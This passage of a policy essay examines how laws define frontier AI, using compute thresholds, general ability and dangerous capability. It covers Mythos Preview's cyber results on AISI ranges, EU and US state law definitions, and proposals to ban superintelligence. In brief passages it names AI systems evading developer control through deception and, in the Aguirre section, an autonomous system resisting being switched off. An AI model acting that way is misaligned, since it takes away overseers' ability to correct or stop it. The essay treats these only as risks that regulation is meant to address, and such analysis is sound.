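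The average of the three correlations with general ability is 0.85. If we treat this as an ordinary correlation, general ability accounts for about 72% of the variation in hazardous knowledge, and *u* has a standard deviation of about 0.53. Assuming scores follow a bell curve, a model one standard deviation behind another in general ability has about a 13% chance of having more hazardous knowledge, and a model only a fifth of a standard deviation behind has about a 41% chance. A general score is therefore quite reliable for telling whether a frontier model is more dangerous than a very weak one, but not much better than chance for comparing two leading models.

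### Did Mythos break away?

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, is a useful test of whether a dangerous skill can improve faster than general ability. Anthropic considered the model's hacking skills too dangerous for general release and gave it only to selected partners, who used it to find flaws in their own software.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests such skills for the government. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, it estimates how long a human expert would need for each hacking task, then calculates the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, or roughly a sixfold increase each year instead of threefold. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then "substantially exceeded both" trends.

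AISI could not tell whether a faster trend had begun. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, so its limit is beyond what the test can measure. AISI also restricts how much text a model can process on each task to keep results comparable over time, which lowers the scores.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus responded to alarm over a graph of the length of software tasks that models can complete. He pointed out that Mythos was "not actually far off trend" on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a broader measure that combines many benchmarks into a single score for general ability.

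*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method behind the index, which places models and benchmarks on one scale. In the version of the formula given in Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, a model with capability *C* is predicted to score 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*))) on a benchmark with difficulty *D*, where *α* is how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The predicted score is 50% when *C* equals *D* and about 73% when *α*(*C* − *D*) is 1. Epoch fits these values to the benchmark scores it has collected, then rescales them so that GPT-5 scores 150 on the index.

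Marcus took his claim from a graph by the writer Ramez Naam. A reader of Todd's newsletter on AI pointed out that this graph does not contain an independent measurement: Naam had converted scores from Anthropic's own version of the index, the same scores that Anthropic used to show a large jump. *How good is Mythos?* (2026) works through both comparisons and adds estimates of its own. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reported a separate index built from hacking benchmarks. The estimates of how far Mythos Preview was ahead of schedule vary a great deal:

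| Measure | Trend used for comparison | Months ahead |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, Anthropic's index | Anthropic's models | 5 to 7 |
| General ability, Epoch's benchmarks | All companies' models | 1 (range −1 to 3.7) |
| General ability, adjusted set of benchmarks | All companies' models | 2 (range 0.3 to 4.5) |
| Hacking, results available in early May | All companies' models | 0.75 (90th percentile 2.6) |
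| Hacking, Epoch's index in June | All companies' models | 7 (range 3 to 13) |

### Separate growth or different yardsticks?

Much of the disagreement comes from using different scales and comparison groups. Anthropic's scores put Mythos five to seven months ahead of the company's earlier models. When those scores are converted to Epoch's scale and compared with the whole industry, the lead shrinks to about a month and a half. Mythos may therefore have been a large advance for Anthropic but a modest one for the industry as a whole.

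The two estimates of hacking skill differ partly because there were two versions of the model. Some of the early tests used an unfinished version that was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5. AISI later tested a stronger version on its cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model must take over in many steps. It completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and a harder range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10. The earlier version had completed the first in 3 of 10 attempts and had never completed the second. Harder benchmarks had also appeared by June. Mythos and GPT-5.5 both scored near the maximum on the older ones, which hid the gap between them.

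A graph's scale can also make the same progress look steady or explosive. Epoch AI finds that the best score on the general index has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year. According to Epoch AI, when the index launched, a 5-point gain meant that the length of software task a model could complete had roughly doubled. At 14 points a year, task length would double about every 4.3 months. AISI's estimated doubling time for hacking before Mythos was 4.7 months, and its estimate for software tasks, based on results from the research group METR, was 4.2 months. Hacking and general ability could therefore be growing at much the same rate, even though the index shows a straight line and AISI's graphs show a steep curve.

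After allowing for all this, there is still some sign that hacking ability grows separately from general ability. On the best available figures, the finished Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead in hacking and only one or two months ahead in general ability. The ranges for these two estimates overlap slightly, between 3 and 4.5 months, so the evidence is only suggestive. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead in hacking, with a range of one to five months.

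Epoch's hacking index can show a sudden jump in hacking ability, but it cannot show whether hacking has grown faster than general ability over several years, because Epoch scales it to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. The general index contains almost no hacking benchmarks, so Mythos's success at hacking did not raise its general score. A regulator who watched only the general index would therefore see little of a jump in hacking.

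The jump also seems to be concentrated in writing exploits, which are pieces of code that take advantage of a software flaw. Epoch separates this from finding the flaw, and most of its benchmarks test exploits. The evidence about finding flaws is less clear. Across 21 organisations, reports of serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. In curl, a heavily checked code library, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

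A skill can also become dangerous while improving on trend. Zvi argues in *Claude Mythos #3* that Mythos was on trend given its size and the time since earlier models, but that its hacking skills crossed a threshold and became "quite scary". AISI's range "The Last Ones", which has 32 steps, shows how this could happen. Suppose a model must succeed at every step and has the same independent chance at each. Raising that chance from 90% to 98% would look like a modest gain on a benchmark, but it would increase the chance of completing the whole attack from about 3% to 52%. Real steps differ in difficulty, but Anthropic's earlier Opus 4.6 did complete 28 of the 32 steps in its best attempt without ever finishing.

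### Four to seven months behind

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone can download the models, run them privately and remove their safeguards. Researchers can use these models to study whether a developer that trails the leaders in general ability is equally far behind in a dangerous skill.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, compares two of them with older closed models. AISI estimates that they perform like frontier models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025:

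| Open-weight model | Individual hacking tasks | "The Last Ones" |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Like Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | Like Opus 4.5, released just under 7 months earlier |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Like Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Worse than Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |

CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards and testing, judged GLM-5.2's overall capabilities to be similar to those of GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025. GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026, so it was about six months behind in general ability, which is within AISI's range for the lag in hacking. This fits the view that general ability and hacking ability rise together, but the comparison covers only one model, and the two institutes used different tests.

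DeepSeek V4-Pro solved individual hacking tasks about as well as Opus 4.5, but on the simulated network it did worse than a model that had not been at the frontier of hacking even when it was new. Hacking therefore takes several skills, and sustaining a long plan may matter as much as technical knowledge. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks, and it cannot tell whether a model that gets stuck lacks technical knowledge or the ability to sustain a plan.

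AISI warns that "inferences to other capabilities cannot be drawn" from its tests. In the equation above, hacking and biology each have their own *u*, so a model's lag in hacking is only indirect evidence about biology. Its developer could have trained it heavily on software but left out sensitive material on viruses, or the reverse. A regulator therefore cannot use the lag of four to seven months to predict when open-weight models will be able to help a novice in a laboratory.

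### Danger without generality

All of these correlations come from models that can take language tests, so they leave out the specialised systems for which a general score would be most misleading. Epoch acknowledges that a highly specialised model may get a low general score despite being very capable in its field. It also requires at least four benchmark results before it gives a model a score, so a system that accepts only molecules or protein sequences as input would usually have none.

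The clearest example of a dangerous capability with almost no general ability is the drug-discovery system that researchers used in 2022 to search for toxic molecules. Its candidates were only predictions, but it could help with one dangerous step.

Biological design tools raise the same problem. An evaluator cannot infer what such a tool can do from its position on a general index, and has to compare its proposals with those of specialists or other tools on the same task. Even that comparison would not measure what the tool can do when combined with a general model.

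These narrow tools also weaken the statistical case for using general ability as a proxy for dangerous capability. Ren and colleagues measured a strong relation between the two among chat models, but they could not include narrow tools, which have very low general ability and, in some cases, very high dangerous skill. The correlation across all AI systems is probably lower, but there is no agreed list of systems from which to calculate it.

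### A cut-off applied to 100 models

Suppose there are 100 models, of which 90 are language models and ten are narrow biological tools. Sixteen of the language models and four of the narrow tools have a critical capability in biology. If every narrow tool has less general ability than any of the language models, a rule that covers every model above some level of general ability can't cover any of the four dangerous tools without also covering all 90 language models.

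For the language models, suppose that the skill has a correlation of 0.85 with general ability, the average from Ren and colleagues, and that both follow a bell curve. A regulator can set the cut-off high, so that it covers only the 10 most general models, or lower, so that it covers 25 or 50. The rounded results are:

| Models covered (invented) | Dangerous, covered | Harmless, covered | Dangerous language models missed | Dangerous narrow tools missed |
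|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10 | 8 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| Top 25 | 14 | 11 | 2 | 4 |
| Top 50 | 16 | 34 | 0 | 4 |

The high cut-off covers few harmless models, but it misses 12 of the 20 dangerous ones. The middle cut-off misses 6, and 11 of the 25 models it covers are harmless. The low cut-off covers every dangerous language model, but it also regulates 34 harmless ones. A cut-off would cover the four narrow tools only if it were low enough to cover practically everything.

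The result is also sensitive to the correlation. If the correlation were 0.6 instead of 0.85, which is possible for a practical skill or for models of similar strength, the middle cut-off would cover only about 10 of the 20 dangerous models. It would then be both over-inclusive and under-inclusive by a wide margin, even though general ability and danger would still rise together on average.

A general score is more useful for deciding which models to test than for deciding which ones are dangerous. In the original example, a regulator with an accurate test for the critical capability could run it on the 50 most general models and all ten biological tools. She would find all 20 dangerous systems with 60 tests instead of 100, without restricting the 40 tested systems that were harmless.

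## Which kind of definition do laws use?

Most laws on advanced AI identify the models they cover by generality and training compute. Dangerous capabilities usually appear later, in the rules on what a developer must assess. Of six American and European measures, only a revoked US executive order included a dangerous capability in its definition, and even that order did not use the capability to determine which companies had to report.

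As of December 2026, two of the six measures are in force. The EU's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and California's SB 53 since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois's law takes effect the same day, but many of its duties begin only in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The other two are Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, and California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024.

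### Executive Order 14110

President Biden's order of October 2023 required companies to report on "dual-use foundation models", meaning models with both civilian and military uses. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, points out that the order defined the term twice. One definition was a description of the model, and a model had to meet every clause:

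| Clause | Kind |
|---|---|
| Trained on broad data, generally without human labels | Proxy for generality |
| At least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) | Proxy for capability |
| Applicable across a wide range of contexts | General property |
| Performs very well at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health, or could easily be modified to do so | Dangerous capability |

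The order gave three examples of such tasks: making it much easier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting flaws, and evading human control through deception. These are close to three of the four dangers that Anderljung and colleagues had listed a few months earlier. A model that could help build a weapon still met the description even if safeguards made it refuse.

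The other definition was temporary. The order required the Department of Commerce to set technical conditions for the reporting duty, and until it did, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained primarily on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Presumably the drafters thought a biological model could be dangerous at a much smaller size. They had no test for that danger, so they used the type of training data as a proxy for it.

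Compute was the only test for general-purpose models in this temporary definition. Companies therefore had to report a huge model even if it was harmless, but not a small model that was excellent at hacking, even though the small model fitted the description.

### SB 1047

California's SB 1047 applied to "covered models". In the version that the state Senate passed in May 2024, a model was covered if its developer trained it with more than 10^26 operations. It was also covered if the developer used enough compute to expect it to perform as well on benchmarks of general performance as a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations.

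The 10^26 FLOP figure is a proxy, while the comparison with a 2024 model concerns a general property. The comparison was meant to keep the law from going out of date. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by two-thirds each year. A model that took 10^26 FLOP to train in 2024 could then be matched in 2027 by one trained with about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. The May version would still cover the 2027 model, but a threshold of 10^26 FLOP alone would not.

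Critics argued that the bill would stifle innovation, and the State Assembly amended it repeatedly. The final version dropped the comparison and added a cost threshold. It covered a model only if training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. A model made by further training a covered model was covered only if that further training used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

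At first the $100 million threshold would have made no difference, because in 2024 any training run above 10^26 operations cost more than that. But computing gets cheaper. If a run cost $150 million in 2024 and prices halved every two years, the same run would cost $75 million in 2026, and the final version would no longer cover the model. The May version was designed to include capable models that used little compute, while the final version was designed to exclude models that used a lot of compute but were cheap to train. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the compute thresholds, but only the legislature could have changed the $100 million threshold.

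Neither version made a dangerous capability a condition of coverage. In his veto message, Newsom objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which also has a threshold of 10^26.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's rules work in three stages, and a specific danger appears only in the last.

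An official must first decide whether a model is general. The definition in Article 3, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 51* reproduces, requires a model to display "significant generality" and to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently. It must also be possible to build the model into various other systems. These are all general properties. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 add a proxy to make them easier to apply. A briefing by Tech Jacks Solutions gives it as 10^23 FLOP for a model that can generate language. The guidelines also accept models that turn text into images or video. The threshold is only an indication, so a model above it that does a single narrow task still isn't general-purpose.

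The next question is whether the model has "systemic risk". Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model qualifies if it has "high impact capabilities", which Article 3 defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Much like the UK government's definition of frontier AI, this test compares a model with other models. The European Commission (2025) describes systemic risks as risks that are specific to the most advanced models and can have a significant impact on the EU market. The Act therefore identifies risky models by how advanced they are rather than by looking for a particular risk.

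Compute is the proxy at this stage as well. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer trained it with more than 10^25 FLOP. According to Technology's Legal Edge, the guidelines let a company contest the presumption by showing from the model's capabilities that it does not present a systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. It must then consider the seven criteria in Annex XIII:

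| Criterion in Annex XIII | Kind |
|---|---|
| Number of parameters | Proxy for capability |
| Quality or size of the training data | Proxy for capability |
| Training compute, or the cost, time or energy of training | Proxy for capability |
| Types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences | General property |
| Benchmark results, including adaptability, autonomy and access to tools | General property |
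| Reach in the EU market, presumed at 10,000 registered business users | Exposure |
| Number of registered end users | Exposure |

The last two criteria concern how many people a model could affect, rather than what it is or what it can do. None of the seven directly covers a model's ability to help build a weapon or break into a network, though the Commission could consider tests of such abilities as part of the evaluations.

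Once a model counts as having systemic risk under the Act, its provider must evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. Particular dangers matter only at this stage. The Code of Practice, a voluntary document that companies can follow to show that they comply, names four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The list includes manipulation, although OpenAI removed persuasion from its own framework.

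The 10^25 FLOP threshold is becoming a worse proxy for comparison with "the most advanced models", because those models advance with every major release while the threshold has not changed. A model just above it may have been near the frontier in 2023 and far behind in 2026, yet the Act still presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities. Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one, and its published text of Article 51 still gives 10^25.

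### California, New York and Illinois

The three American state laws have almost identical definitions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as a common template that began in California. The clauses come from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025):

| Clause | Kind |
|---|---|
| Trained on a broad data set | Proxy for generality |
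| Designed for generality of output | General property |
| Adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks | General property |
| Trained with more than 10^26 operations | Proxy for capability |
| Developer's annual revenue above $500 million (for the main duties) | Proxy for resources |

The first three clauses define a foundation model, and the compute clause determines which foundation models count as frontier models. The bill from the New York State Senate (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeat these clauses nearly word for word. New York's original act also required a training cost above $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, but lawmakers replaced that test with California's definition.

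Danger comes in through a separate term, "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model doing at least one of three things:

- giving expert-level help to create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
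- carrying out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

This risk-based definition specifies a harm, its scale and a list of ways it could occur. The harm is far smaller than the thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in OpenAI's framework. But the definition doesn't affect which models the law covers. The law would not cover a model that could do all three things if its developer had trained it with 9 × 10^25 operations.

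The state laws also leave the capability thresholds to the companies. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it defines and assesses the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk. In California, a developer that fails to follow its own framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, so a company's voluntary threshold can become enforceable. The vagueness that Stelling and colleagues found in company frameworks matters more under such a law, because it is hard to prove that a company broke a promise to act "as appropriate". Illinois adds a yearly audit by an independent third party from 2028, but an auditor can only check a vague threshold as written.

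One exclusion resembles a test of uplift. A risk does not count if it comes from information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". A model that repeats a textbook's explanation of a method therefore creates no catastrophic risk under the law, but the exclusion does not apply if the only other source is another company's chatbot. This means a developer cannot defend a dangerous model by arguing that its rivals' models are equally dangerous. OpenAI gets a similar result by comparing its models with the tools of 2021.

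SB 53's whistleblower protections are broader because their definition of catastrophic risk covers any foundation model, whatever its training compute. If a company has trained a frontier model, the law also protects an employee responsible for safety who reports a danger from one of its smaller models. The company must report serious incidents to the state only when they involve its frontier models, although the law encourages it to report others.

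The federal government could still challenge these laws. Alston & Bird reports that President Trump issued an executive order in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws that his administration considers burdensome. Under its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

### Three invented models under each definition

Three invented models show how much these choices matter. The first is a large general model that a company trains with 2 × 10^26 FLOP at a cost of $200 million. The company finds no dangerous capability in any test. The second is a small hacking model, a language model with 40 billion parameters trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP. It is mediocre at most tasks but very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The third is a biological model that a laboratory trains on DNA and protein sequences with 2 × 10^23 FLOP. It accepts and produces only sequences.

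| Definition | Large general model | Small hacking model | Biological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, description | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Executive Order 14110, compute test | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| SB 1047, May 2024 | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| SB 1047, final version | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Presumed covered, but the company can contest it | Only if judged to have equivalent capabilities or impact | Not covered |
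| SB 53, RAISE Act and Illinois's law | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The order's description is the only definition that clearly covers the hacking model and leaves out the large general one. It also leaves out the biological model, which handles only sequences and so does not apply across a wide range of contexts. The order's compute test covers the general and biological models but not the hacking model, even though it was supposed to stand in for the description until the Department of Commerce produced something better.

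It is unclear how EU law would classify the hacking model. The model arguably has high-impact capabilities because it matches the best models at hacking, but Article 3 compares "capabilities" in general, and the law does not specify whether one skill is enough. If it is not, the Commission could try to designate the model under Annex XIII, but the model's poor results on other tasks would count against designation. Annex XIII mentions biological sequences, but it applies only to general-purpose models. The biological model does not qualify as one because it generates no language, even though its training used more than 10^23 FLOP.

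Covering the large general model is not obviously a mistake. Tests found no dangerous skills in it, but testers can miss things, and people can draw new abilities from a model after release. A legislator might include it to get early warning about unfamiliar models, but not if the law is meant to regulate only dangerous ones. Most of the definitions leave out the hacking model, which is harder to justify because it is the only one of the three with a known dangerous skill.

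### Compute, capability and risk

*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes compute as a proxy for a proxy. Compute is a proxy for capability, because models tend to become more capable as developers train them with more computing power. Capability is in turn a proxy for risk, because a more capable model can usually do more harm. The paper warns that rules with several layers of proxies are especially likely to stop serving their purpose.

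Each connection can fail separately. Better training methods weaken the connection between compute and capability because they let a developer build an equally capable model with less compute. Specialisation weakens the connection between capability and risk, as the hacking model shows. A very capable model can also pose little risk if its developer removed dangerous knowledge from the training data or if few people can access it.

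In principle, training compute should track danger less closely than general ability does, because it is one step further from the danger and errors add up at each step. The measurements by Ren and colleagues suggest that the gap may be smaller than expected. Among their chat models, compute tracked hazardous knowledge at least as closely as general ability did. But their sample ranged from tiny models to large ones, while a legal threshold has to separate models near the top of the range, where size is probably a weaker guide to hazardous knowledge.

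A threshold may also change how developers behave. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one when people aim at it. A company could train a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP, stay below the American threshold, and then improve it in a second run with another 3 × 10^25. The three state laws address this by adding the compute from the original training to that from all later training by the developer, which would put this model over the threshold at 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. They do not mention the compute a model uses to answer a question, or the harness around it. ARC Prize's two scores for Astra differed by 37 points because of the harness, but probably neither harness would change the training total under these laws.

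### What two older rules got wrong

Two of Maas's examples of governance misspecification are the American export limit on powerful computers and the Outer Space Treaty's ban on weapons "in orbit". Both rules came to serve their purposes less well, but in different ways.

The export limit failed because the technology advanced faster than the rule. The Clinton administration repeatedly raised the threshold to avoid hurting American manufacturers, but this did not help for long. Eventually the unit, theoretical operations per second, stopped being a useful measure of what a computer could do. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes the controls as "ineffective at best" for several years. Maas's review for the Institute for Law & AI adds that they may have harmed national security by holding back the domestic industry.

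The treaty failed because Soviet engineers designed a weapon around its wording, and no update to a number would have closed that gap.

AI compute thresholds have both problems, and the first is worse than it was for computers. Officials in the 1990s knew which way to move their number, but an AI regulator has reasons to move a threshold both up and down. Cheaper hardware pushes more unremarkable models over 10^25 FLOP, which is a reason to raise it. Better training methods let developers build dangerous models with less compute, which is a reason to lower it. No single figure can solve both of these problems. Raising the EU's threshold to 10^26, for example, would relieve companies that are well behind the frontier, but it would also put a model like the invented hacker even further below the threshold.

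### Who can change the threshold

How quickly a threshold can keep up with the technology depends on who can change it. The European Commission can amend the EU's figure, and add benchmarks to it, through a delegated act, which does not require the full process for a new law. In California, the legislature must pass any change to the definitions. By January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update them.

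The instructions for this yearly review favour compute. The department must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. These criteria resemble Schuett's requirement that a definition be practicable and another criterion, recorded by Maas, that it be clear in advance. The department must also ensure that "frontier model" still refers to models at the frontier of development. The instructions do not require it to check whether the definition still covers the models with dangerous capabilities.

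A federal definition in the United States would face further obstacles. An agency that wants to change a regulation normally has to publish a proposal, take public comments and respond to them, which takes from several months to several years. White House review of important rules can add several more months. Agencies can skip some of these steps for good cause, as the Commerce Department did in October 2023 when it waived a 30-day wait for a rule on exports of AI chips to China.

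Courts have also become less willing to accept an agency's reading of a vague term. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* illustrates the earlier approach with a dispute over a federal law on "small electric motors". In 2010, the Department of Energy decided that the term included motors of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that anything above 1 horsepower was too powerful to be small. The court upheld the rule because it found the law ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable.

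Since the Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright* in 2024, a court in such a case would choose the better reading itself, unless Congress had given the department the power to define the term. "Frontier model" is at least as vague as "small". If Congress wants an agency to keep such a definition up to date, it has to grant that power explicitly and broadly enough. An agency allowed only to adjust a compute figure might have no authority to switch to another measure if compute stopped being informative, as theoretical operations per second did.

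### The case for compute

Legislators keep choosing compute despite these problems, mainly because a developer can estimate it before training starts. For language models, a common approximation is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. A company that plans to train a model with 500 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens can work out months ahead that it will need about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and that the state laws will apply.

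Nobody can measure a dangerous capability before training, because testers need at least a partly trained model. A duty that begins when a test shows the danger therefore comes too late to govern training or early use inside the company. California and New York instead cover any developer that has started training and "intends to use" enough compute to pass the threshold. They can do this because a company can state its planned compute in a budget, which it can't do for a level of danger.

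Compute is also a single number that is hard to manipulate, and two honest engineers with the same records should get nearly the same result. Capability tests are much less settled, and experts might disagree about which ones to run. A court could not easily decide whether a model shows what the order calls "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security".

Another defence of the threshold does not depend on compute tracking danger. When the order and SB 1047 adopted 10^26 FLOP, the most capable models had used at most about 5 × 10^25. A model above the threshold would have used at least twice as much compute as any model people had experience with, and a regulator could reasonably want to examine it for that reason. Similarly, under American chemical law, the Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of substances already made in the country and treats any substance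 missing from it as new.

This defence only holds for a time. A chemical stops being new when the agency adds it to the list, but a fixed compute threshold continues to cover models long after people understand them. If the threshold is meant to capture novel models, it has to rise with the largest training runs, whereas if it is meant to capture dangerous ones, it may have to fall. A law that doesn't specify which purpose it serves gives the people who review it little guidance.

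Compute makes most sense as a trigger for tests. The state laws already use it this way for large developers, which must assess whether their frontier models have dangerous capabilities. A law that uses compute this way also needs another way to cover models that use little of it. In the EU, the Commission can designate models, the May version of SB 1047 compared models with those of 2024, and the executive order set a lower threshold for biology. The three state laws have nothing comparable. California's legislature acknowledged in its findings that models behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

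## Can a ban, a treaty or a contract be tied to AGI or superintelligence?

Most laws on advanced AI rely on training compute, but some people have tried to tie consequences directly to AGI or superintelligence. Campaigners want to ban superintelligence, and for several years a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft depended on whether AGI existed.

The best-known call for a ban is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on 22 October 2025 and reported in Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Its signatories want nobody to develop superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done "safely and controllably", along with "strong public buy-in". The statement now has 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 through the campaign group Ekō. Signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton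 and Yoshua Bengio, the conservative broadcaster Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, who was President Obama's national security adviser.

The sentence they signed does not define superintelligence, but a short introduction above it describes AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Hardin (2026), writing for the institute in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, gives a looser definition that only requires the AI to outperform all humans at "most" cognitive tasks. A system that narrowly beat every human at 700 out of 1,000 cognitive tasks would be a superintelligence by the looser definition but not by the stricter one.

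The statement also does not specify who would decide that scientists agree, what would count as public buy-in, or when ordinary AI research becomes "development of superintelligence". The institute's poll found that 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. This suggests there is no public buy-in now, but it does not show how much support would count as buy-in.

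Even the signatories disagree about whether the statement calls for a ban. The computer scientist Stuart Russell called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it an "unequivocal call for a global ban".

The blog post *New statement calls for not building superintelligence* describes a dispute over this vagueness. The policy analyst Dean Ball objected that any workable version of the ban "would not feel nice to sign", and that he did not see how existing research could continue under a ban that lasts until someone proves superintelligence safe. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that people rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour is far easier to restrict.

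Tegmark is right that people can oppose something before they can define it precisely. But child labour laws do set ages and hours, and an inspector can check a child's age against a birth certificate. Nobody has a comparable way to check whether a model is a superintelligence.

A reader of the same post, who had signed the statement, thought it should also cover AGI. The reader imagined an uploaded human mind that never needs to sleep. Its owner could turn it into a superintelligence just by adding hardware to make it think faster, or by running many copies in parallel. If that is right, a ban that begins at superintelligence would let a company legally build a system that needs only more chips to become superintelligent.

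### Autonomy, generality and intelligence together

Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, wants to stop development before full AGI. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, defines AGI by three properties that happen to share its initials:

- *Autonomy* is independence of action.
- *Generality* is broad scope and adaptability.
- *Intelligence* is competence at cognitive tasks.

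Full AGI has all three at or above the level of the most capable humans. Aguirre avoids the phrase "human-level" because people's abilities differ enormously and an AI system may be far better than people at arithmetic and far worse at something else.

He wants to prevent the combination of intelligence, generality and autonomy because he thinks it makes humans so effective and would allow machines to replace them wholesale. Without generality, a brilliant system can take over one job but not the others around it. Without autonomy, it needs people to direct it, and without intelligence, it fails at anything difficult. A system with all three could run a company, improve its own design and resist being switched off.

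Aguirre would make developers strictly liable for harm from systems that combine the three properties, so they would have to pay even if they had been careful. Developers of more limited systems would get some protection. A company could therefore reduce its liability by leaving out one of the properties, for example by building a very capable general assistant that cannot act without approval. Aguirre calls such controllable systems "Tool AI" and expects them to provide most of what people want from AI, including new medicines.

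This is still an essence-based definition, because a system qualifies by its general properties, whether or not it has any particular dangerous skill. The toxin designer does not qualify, since it is neither general nor autonomous. Aguirre would apply lighter rules to specialised systems like that, in proportion to their risk. But he chose the definition because of the danger. *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, explains that he names levels of AI because they mark "crucial thresholds in terms of AI's effects on society and humanity". His approach is therefore risk-based in Schuett's sense, since he starts from a risk and looks for the properties responsible.

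Aguirre also sets a much higher threshold for AGI than the name suggests. He requires a system to perform essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts, and points out that no human can do this. Hendrycks and colleagues require only the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. A ban on AGI in Aguirre's sense would cover nearly the same systems as a ban on superintelligence as the statement's introduction defines it.

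### Banning the steps before AGI

Some proposals for a ban define AGI by the outcome they are meant to prevent. A post on the forum LessWrong, *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, gives a typical wording: "whatever AI companies develop that could lead to human extinction". The post argues that such a rule cannot apply until the harm has happened, when nobody would be left to enforce it.

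That goes slightly too far, because "could lead to" does not require that anyone has died. A regulator could act on a prediction, but she would have to convince a court that an unfinished system might end humanity, and the developer would bring experts to deny it. The court would have nothing else to examine under this definition, so she would probably lose or act too late.

Some people point out that courts handle vague terms all the time. The lawyer replies that when a court confuses murder with manslaughter, the result is tragic but society survives. The lawyer adds that companies exploit vagueness, as multinationals do when they avoid taxes without quite breaking the law, and that a ban on AGI would be useless if companies could avoid it 80% of the time.

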